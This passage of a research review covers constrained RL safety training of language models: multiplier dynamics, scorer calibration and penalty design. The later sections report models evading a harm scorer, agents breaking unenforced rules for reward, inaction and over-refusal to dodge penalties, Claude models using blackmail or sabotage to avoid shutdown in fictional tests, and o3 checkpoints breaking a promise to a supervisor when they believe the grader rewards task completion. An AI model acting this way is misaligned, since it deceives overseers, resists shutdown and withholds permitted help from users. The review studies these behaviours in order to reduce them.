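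Combining reward and cost before standardising them cut both violation rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers remained small. The effective weights on cost were much larger than the multipliers and fluctuated widely. With separate standardising, the rates rose towards the thresholds and the agent reached its goal more reliably. Combining first was safer in this experiment, but it was more cautious than the developers had asked for, and they could not control by how much. In a further test with fixed weights, combining first gave nearly the lowest possible lava rate even at a weight of 0.01, while separate standardising reduced the rate gradually as the weight rose.

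The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model that plans four seconds of driving. The constraints required 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay within the drivable area and 99% to keep to the correct direction. The test had 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones that start from a bad position or heading. All columns but the last show results for the real scenes.

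| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate scaling | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
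| Constrained GRPO, separate scaling | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Separate scaling gave the best overall score on real scenes, mainly by keeping more plans on the drivable area, but 7% of its plans still left that area when the threshold allowed 1%. PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions and scored higher on the synthetic scenes, but it needed a second 3-billion-parameter network for its value functions. The table has one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

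The training curves are more informative about the mechanism. When reward and cost were combined before scaling, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below 99%. The vehicle's progress kept rising even though it now had almost no weight. The shared denominator would produce this pattern if the 16 plans for a scene often either all stayed on the road or all left it. With separate scaling, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell.

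In the mathematics experiment, the main reward was for short answers to school-level word problems. Correctness, usually the main reward, was a constraint, as were the answer's format and whether it was an integer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test set.

| Qwen2.5 model | Required in training | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined first | Separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
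| 1.5 billion | 75 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.2 |
| 3 billion | 90 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 |

Combining the rewards before scaling them let the brevity reward dominate on the largest model, whose answers averaged 120 tokens, compared with 257 under separate scaling. GDPO also standardises each reward separately but uses fixed weights, so its lower scores suggest that the adjustable multipliers also contribute. With separate scaling, the policies met every threshold on the training problems but fell 4 to 10 percentage points short on the test set, so developers need to leave a margin for the thresholds to hold on new data.

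### Ranking responses and estimating a rate

The costs in these experiments were exact because a program can check whether a car left the road. For a language model, the cost is usually another model's estimate. The policy update compares the estimates for responses to the same prompt, so they have to rank those responses correctly. The multiplier update compares the average estimate with the threshold, so the average also has to equal the actual rate of harm.

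A scorer can rank responses well but get their average score wrong. For example, cubing every score between 0 and 1 leaves the order unchanged but turns 0.2 into 0.008. Developers usually build and evaluate scorers for ranking, as Han points out, and a ranking measure can't detect an error in the average.

Han used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the scorer, without further training. Han prompted it with a yes-or-no question about each response and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The scores ranked harmful responses well. But on benign prompts, the average refusal score was 0.18, while a stronger judge model labelled only 2% of the responses as refusals.

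### Where the multiplier can stop

Let $h$ be the actual rate of harm and $b$ the scorer's bias, so that the average score is $h + b$. With threshold $d$, learning rate $\eta$ and a maximum of $\lambda_{\max}$, each update adds $\eta(h + b - d)$ to the multiplier and then keeps the result between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. A multiplier strictly between these limits can stay constant only if the added amount is zero. At 0, it can also stay constant if the amount is negative, because the floor blocks any decrease. At the maximum, it can stay constant if the amount is positive. There are therefore three possible resting states:

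| State | Multiplier | Average score | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ | $h + b = d$ | $h = d - b$ |
| Inactive | 0 | $h + b \le d$ | $h \le d - b$ |
| Saturated | $\lambda_{\max}$ | $h + b \ge d$ | $h \ge d - b$ |

Suppose the threshold is a 10% harm rate. If the scores are 4 points too high on average, the multiplier settles when the actual harm rate is 6%. If they are 15 points too low and the policy is harmful 20% of the time, the average score is 5%, so the constraint appears to hold and the multiplier drops to zero, although the harm rate is twice the limit. If the scores are 16 points too high, the multiplier could settle only at an actual harm rate of −6%. No policy can achieve that, so the multiplier climbs to its maximum, and that maximum, rather than the threshold, determines the outcome.

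The 16-point case is Han's refusal score. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a 10% limit on refusals, an average score of 0.18 adds 0.04 to the multiplier at each step, or 3.2 over a run of 80 steps. The observed multiplier was 2.8. Training therefore heavily penalized refusals of benign requests although almost none occurred, and this penalty appears to have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests too.

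The inactive state has a parallel in methods with value functions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of constraint violations during training.

Han's derivation leaves out noise and shows only where the multiplier can stop, so it does not rule out the oscillations that Stooke and colleagues observed. It also treats the bias as a property of the final policy. The bias in the refusal score stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout a run, but the bias in the harm score changed with the policy.

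To test the three states, Han distorted the scores without changing their order. These runs used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs probabilities for fixed questions. Only the penalty and the multiplier update used the distorted scores. The threshold was 10% for both harm and refusals. The multipliers in the table come from one seed, and the harm rates are averages over three seeds.

| Scores | Final multipliers (harm, refusal) | Harm rate |
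|---|---|---|
| Inflated ($p^{0.3}$) | 10, 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42, 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84, 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated ($p^3$) | 0, 0 | 12.2% |

Without any threshold, the harm rate was 11.0%. In every seed, inflated scores drove both multipliers to the maximum of 10, and deflated scores switched both constraints off. Deflated scores are more dangerous because both constraints would appear comfortably satisfied in the training log.

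### Repairing both faults

Han's main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model, which answers requests that combine text and images. Training ran for 80 steps on 120 harmful and 200 benign prompts, with four responses to each. The limits on harm and refusals were again 10%. The test used 1,037 adversarial prompts, many of which hide the harmful request in an image. A separate judge model labelled the responses.

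Han calibrated the scores by having the judge model label responses from an unconstrained run, then fitting a non-decreasing step function that converts each score to an estimated rate. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01. The penalty and the multiplier update use the calibrated scores. The basic reward uses the raw scores because a step function gives many different responses the same score, which erases differences the policy could learn from. In a test with Jev, using calibrated scores in the basic reward too raised the harm rate from 5.7% to 7.0%.

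These are the harm rates for the Qwen3.5 scorer, averaged over three seeds:

| Scaling of advantages | Harm threshold | Scores for the threshold | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (standard GRPO) | None | – | 8.9% |
| Ordinary | 10% | Calibrated | 10.2% |
| Separate for reward and cost | 10% | Raw | 7.6% |
| Separate for reward and cost | 10% | Calibrated | 4.8% |
| None | None | – | 13.1% |
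| None | 10% | Raw | 11.9% |
| None | 10% | Calibrated | 6.1% |

The 10.2% and 4.8% runs both used calibrated scores, so the difference between them is due to the scaling. Under ordinary scaling, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm was no lower in any seed than without a threshold. Harm may even have been slightly higher because of the step function. The multiplier cancels exactly only if the penalty and the basic reward use the same scores. Here, a large multiplier made the standardised reward depend mostly on the calibrated scores, which distinguish fewer responses.

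Calibration accounts for the difference between 7.6% and 4.8%. The two repairs together lowered harm by 4.2 points compared with standard GRPO (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.1), and harm fell in every seed. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, harm fell from 28.9% under standard GRPO to 12.8%.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also lets the multiplier take effect. Harm rates are higher without the division, partly because the updates are smaller, since dividing by a standard deviation below 1 enlarges the advantages. With calibrated scores, the policy stayed about twice as close to the reference model as with separate scaling.

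Training for safety added few refusals of benign queries, but the rate depends on the test. The model with both repairs refused 4.0% of 100 benign queries from MOSSBench that merely look risky, compared with 1.3% under standard GRPO and 3.0% before training. It refused fewer than 1% of 300 safe situations from MSSBench. The headline figure of at most 2% pools the two sets. MOSSBench is the harder test and supplied the benign training prompts. With only 100 queries, the increase of about three refusals over standard GRPO is hard to distinguish from chance. A system prompt that told the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0% but led it to refuse 25% of the same MOSSBench queries.

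The absolute harm rates also depend on the judge. For a calibrated model trained without scaling, the text-only judge flagged 7.1% of responses as harmful, while a judge that also receives the image flagged 12.6%. With either judge, calibrated scores led to less harm than raw ones. A human annotator who labelled 200 responses agreed more closely with the text-only judge. The same judge labelled the calibration and test data, which could favour the calibrated models, but calibrating with labels from a Llama model gave a similar harm rate, 6.6% instead of 6.1%.

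A run of 80 steps may also be too short for the multiplier to settle. In one calibrated run, the judge flagged 3.2% of responses as harmful over the last 20 steps, far below the 10% limit, so the multiplier had probably overshot. With Jev and a limit of 5%, the average score was 9% at the end and the multiplier was still rising.

One claim for thresholds is that they replace a search for the right weight. In theory, fixing the multiplier at its final value should give the same policy, but it did not when Han tried this with Jev. In one seed, the 10% threshold had given 7.6% harm and a final multiplier of 1.42. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0% harm, no better than having no penalty, while a fixed weight of 2, close to the multiplier's peak during the run, gave 8.1%. The strong penalty early in the run evidently accounted for much of the reduction in harm. *CARGO-VL* (2026), which uses GRPO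 with limits on unsupported answers and excessive deferral in a vision-language model, also reports that adjustable multipliers helped. Freezing them was among the changes that brought back one-sided answers or over-deferral.

### When the costs do not differ

Calibration can correct scores that rank well but have the wrong average, but it can't help when the scores contain no ranking. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. A learned model predicts the rewards correctly but predicts zero cost for both actions. The multiplier rises because measurements of the real cost reveal the violation. But it multiplies a predicted cost of zero for both actions, so the policy prefers the unsafe action however large the multiplier becomes.

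GRPO has the same limit when all the responses to a prompt are equally harmful, because their cost advantages are zero whatever the multiplier. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. The paper also shows that a bonus for varied responses, a common addition to GRPO, can make the problem worse when there is no safety signal, by spreading probability over more kinds of unsafe response. Han avoided the problem by choosing training prompts from the 130, out of 598 candidates, that drew both harmful and harmless answers in four tries. This selection makes training efficient but leaves out the prompts on which the model is most consistently unsafe.

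A more direct solution is to show the model a safe answer. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* adds a term that raises the probability of a written safe response to each harmful prompt, which works even when every sampled response is unsafe. It also applies the reference-model penalty only to benign prompts, so the penalty does not pull the model back towards its old answers to harmful ones. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave harmful responses 38.2% of the time before training, 32.6% after ordinary GRPO and 3.2% after the full method. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both methods reduced harmful responses from 52.3% to around 20%, but ordinary GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%, while the full method left it at 0.4%.

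### A threshold for robot arms

*SafeDojo* (2026) standardises rewards and costs separately to train a robot arm that uses camera images to follow natural-language instructions. The policy trains inside a learned video simulator, so its mistakes cause no physical damage. One network scores task progress from the predicted images, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each moment. GRPO compares 16 simulated attempts at a time, and a multiplier adjusts the weight on collisions.

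In tests with obstacles near the target object, the arm completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best earlier method. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the path, an arrangement absent from training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On a single task, replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one raised overall success from 60% to 68% but lowered collision-free success from 48% to 46%. The drop in collision-free success is too small to show whether adjusting the multiplier helps.

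The constraint has the weakness Han describes. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest predicted collision probabilities, not the probability that the attempt includes a collision. The collision predictor ranks well, but nobody calibrated its average. At the end of training, the average cost was 0.101 against a limit of 0.2, so the multiplier was falling. In the test with obstacles near the target, the arm finished 64.50% of tasks in total, so at least 11% of its attempts succeeded despite a collision. *SafeDojo* therefore states that meeting the limit in simulation does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

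## What harm penalties do to behaviour

A model can lower its harm score by giving safer help, which is what developers want. It can also refuse more requests, stop acting, or write harmful replies that the scorer misses. The score falls in every case, so developers need other measurements to find out what changed. They also need to know how much harm the same training would cause without a penalty, as a baseline for any claimed gain.

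### Training without a harm term

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this baseline for models trained on mathematics and coding with automatically checked answers. Averaged over several models and five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, raised it by 24.8 points.

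The average hides differences between models. These are the shares of harmful responses on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model and training task | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coding | 14.3% | 14.9% |
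| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Harm fell for the model that started out most harmful, but rose by 5.8 points for the safest one, which has 32 billion parameters. That rise is nearly four times its standard error, although the model's harm rates on the four smaller sets barely changed. The finding that this training does not reduce safety is therefore less certain for models that are already fairly safe.

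Cho and colleagues explain the small average change with a simplified model in which a response follows one of several paths. Each path has a probability $g$ of being correct and a probability $s$ of being safe. With a reference-model penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each path's original probability by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The change in safety is then

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

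with both quantities computed under the reference model. If correctness and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But this derivation lets the policy adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can also change its answers to harmful requests.

Mathematics problems seldom reward harm, but Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more than any strategy that obeys it. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs and can produce more by sending requests to an external service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the cap. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO, either on the task reward alone or on that reward minus 1 for each attempt that broke a rule.

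| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed under the cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed under a higher cap | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

With the penalty, the violation rate was 19 percentage points lower than the untrained model's and 67 points lower than after training without the penalty. When the instructions raised the cap on requests, the model used the extra requests without a violation in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not just learned to send few requests.

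A fixed penalty like this favours compliance only if it is larger than the extra reward from the best violation. If the best compliant attempt earns 0.7 and the best non-compliant one earns 1.0, the penalty must be above 0.3. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule incurs no further penalty for breaking it again.

Rule-breaking can spread even if few training tasks reward it. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded it, 97.9% of test attempts under the cap contained a profitable violation after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules only partly corrected the behaviour.

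### The inaction trap

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises individual actions that a program can recognise as rule-breaking and rewards the final outcome separately. Li and Shi tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by issuing real shell commands. They penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

Over five seeds, the agent committed 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 when trained on outcomes alone. With the penalty, it also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. It completed 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, but success was so rare and variable that the experiment could not have detected even a large relative loss of usefulness.

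Low success rates are also where a penalty can contribute most. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 violations. The outcomes alone give GRPO nothing to learn from. If each violation subtracts a fixed amount from an attempt's reward, the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. For an outcome $O$ and a rule-based score $\Phi$ with weight $\beta$, the variance of the combined reward within a group is

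$$\text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

Only the middle term is left when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. In the second case, a penalty can still teach a capable agent to succeed without breaking rules.

The attempt with no violations may have been the one that did nothing. If so, it gets the highest advantage, and training makes doing nothing more likely. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write formal proofs, with a penalty for failed proof steps and no other reward. The success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds, because the easiest way to avoid a failed step is not to attempt one. Adding a credit for progress fixed this on only one seed.

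Their four design rules are meant to prevent this. Developers should penalise specific actions, such as calling a customer who has declined contact, and never a lack of progress. The outcome reward should remain the agent's main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the compliant alternative, so that the agent learns what to do instead.

The last rule is that the agent must be able to discover the compliant action but not fake it. In one test, an agent had to request access before writing to a protected file, but it never tried requesting access by chance. Every method based on reward alone failed. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time.

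A rule can be checkable and still be the wrong one to train on. On airline customer-service tasks, an agent trained with generic rules, such as confirming before acting, stopped making risky calls and its reward collapsed. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided the collapse but did no better on average than training on outcomes alone. The policy rules covered which changes to a booking were forbidden, but not which permitted change the customer wanted.

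The trap matters for Lagrangian methods too, because a multiplier stuck at a high maximum acts much like a penalty used alone. P3O's failure to learn RacecarCircle may be an example from robot control.

### Refusing more

Refusal is a language model's equivalent of inaction. A model that refuses everything meets any limit on harmful answers, so the other part of the objective has to penalize refusals. Including ordinary benign prompts in training may not be enough. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes safety training with verifiable rewards that took its benign examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model became much safer, but its refusal rate on one set of benign prompts rose from 10% to 67%.

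The proposed remedy is to include benign prompts in the training data that contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones. Words like "inject", "drop" and "execute" occur both in requests for attacks and in everyday database programming. If the training data contain both uses, the model can't separate them by vocabulary alone. This fits the vision-language results, where refusals rose on benign queries that look risky.

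Some researchers count needless refusal as reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's definition of hacking includes short templated refusals and output that is safe but less helpful than a reference answer. The paper also takes the cases where the training reward scores the new model's reply above the earlier model's, and measures what fraction of those new replies are hacks. A high fraction would mean that the reward itself encourages bad replies.

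### Harm that the scorer misses

Training can also lead a policy to produce harmful replies that the scorer fails to flag. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, the scorer that Han used in some experiments. Before any training, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with high confidence but never confidently flagged a harmless one. A policy that exploits Jev's confident errors would therefore move towards harmful responses that Jev passes.

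They tracked confidently missed harm both as a share of harmful responses and as a share of all responses. Suppose that early in training, 200 of 1,000 responses to harmful prompts are harmful, and Jev confidently passes 20 of them. Later, 30 of 1,000 are harmful, and Jev confidently passes 12. Missed harm has risen from 10% to 40% of harmful responses but fallen from 2% to 1.2% of all responses. The model is safer, although Jev now detects a smaller share of the remaining harm. If missed harm had also risen as a share of all responses, the policy would have been evading the scorer.

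Lee and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO and used other judges to estimate how much harm Jev missed. When the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically clear in seven. However, the share of harm that Jev missed rose in most of the 11 runs.

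Missed harm increased in both runs when the reward was 1 for any probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, probably because every passing response got the same reward. If Jev gives two responses probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, both get a reward of 1. When the reward is based on the probability itself, GRPO turns that small difference into a clear preference for the second response.

The probability-based reward, combined with a helpfulness score on other prompts, reduced successful attacks on the Llama model from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on HarmBench, an outside test with its own classifier.

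Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem, because Jev makes these mistakes with high confidence, and stronger judges often make them too. Human annotators identified ten harmful responses that Jev had passed with high confidence late in training, and no language-model judge, including the most advanced, flagged more than one of them. Calibration like Han's wouldn't help either, because it can't separate a harmful response from a harmless one with the same score.

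Even a scorer that makes few mistakes can fail as a penalty. Li and Shi replaced their rule-checking program with a critic that used the model itself to detect violations. The critic caught every violation, and 94% of the cases it flagged were real. Agents trained with the critic averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, while agents trained with the program averaged 0.38 and completed it a third of the time, though results with the program varied widely over its three seeds. Freezing the critic made no difference, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to its false alarms rather than to changes in the critic during training.

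### Loss of general ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including its own, NSPO, and two other safety-training methods, W-DOOR and BFPO. Lower is better in the first results column, and higher is better in the rest.

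| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Mathematics, MATH | Coding, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 94.4% | 74.8% | 24.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 76.0% | 37.2% | 22.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 95.2% | 74.6% | 24.4% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 94.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% |

Niu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF lowered the mathematics score by 30 points and more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. On a Llama 3 model, that rate rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. Their models were already fairly safe at the start, whereas Dai and colleagues had started from a much more harmful one. If a model's average harm score starts below the threshold, the multiplier on the harm penalty shrinks and training mostly optimises for helpfulness. That could explain the result, but Niu and colleagues did not test it.

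A reference-model penalty is the usual way to keep a model from losing ability. In one set of experiments, GRPO without this penalty made the models safe but considerably less capable. Adding the penalty preserved their ability but removed much of the safety gain.

NSPO instead removes the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. Before training, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and coding examples through the model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a layer has weights $W$, its outputs on these examples are $WK$. Any change $\Delta$ to the weights with $\Delta K = 0$ leaves them as they were:

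$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

Changes of this kind form the null space that gives the method its name. To find it, the program computes the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keeps those with eigenvalues close to zero, the directions that the general examples hardly use. It then projects every gradient onto these directions. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and general tasks use only the first. If the safety gradient for the two weights is (3, 4), the projection keeps (0, 4).

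Niu and colleagues proved that a small enough step along the projected gradient doesn't make the safety objective worse. The step may not improve it much, though, if safety and general ability depend on the same directions. Protecting more examples leaves less room for safety training. When they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined. The exact guarantee assumes plain gradient steps. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can move the update out of the null space onto which the gradient was projected.

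NSPO's results are strong on both counts, but the comparison doesn't include a dedicated test of over-refusal. A model can maintain its mathematics and coding scores while refusing more requests that only sound dangerous.

### Beyond the penalised cases

A lower penalty score is most valuable if the model also behaves better in situations that training did not cover. Shen tested this by moving agents from resource tasks to publishing tasks in which the approval rules changed partway through. The agent trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. Some of that gap may exist because training without the penalty made the second agent's behaviour worse. In another transfer test, from software repair to resource allocation, the penalty reduced profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4% of attempts.

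*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where training on one set of dilemmas carried over poorly to another. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that refused to act this way, but misbehaviour on the original test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

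Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best result on the test and did better in the audits. These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to harmful requests sped up improvement on the dilemmas.

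A model can do well on penalised cases and badly elsewhere by learning what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. A model whose only goal is to do what its developers want should still do it when it believes the grader rewards something else.

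The test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that needed the tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports how often each copy broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
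| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise most of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have scored well on an ordinary honesty test. On neutral questions of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues tested a clipped objective with a cost constraint, so their results don't show how often a harm threshold produces such behaviour. The results do identify a risk for this kind of objective. A cost model is also a grader, so a policy can meet the harm threshold by learning which answers the cost model penalises. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what is rewarded without changing its underlying preferences.

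Later training can also undo a safety gain. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures how the safety reward of GRPO-trained models changes after further fine-tuning on general instructions. Its modified method performs about as well as GRPO on safety before this fine-tuning and preserves more of the safety reward after it. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains in tool-using agents survived later training for helpfulness, contrary to most earlier work.
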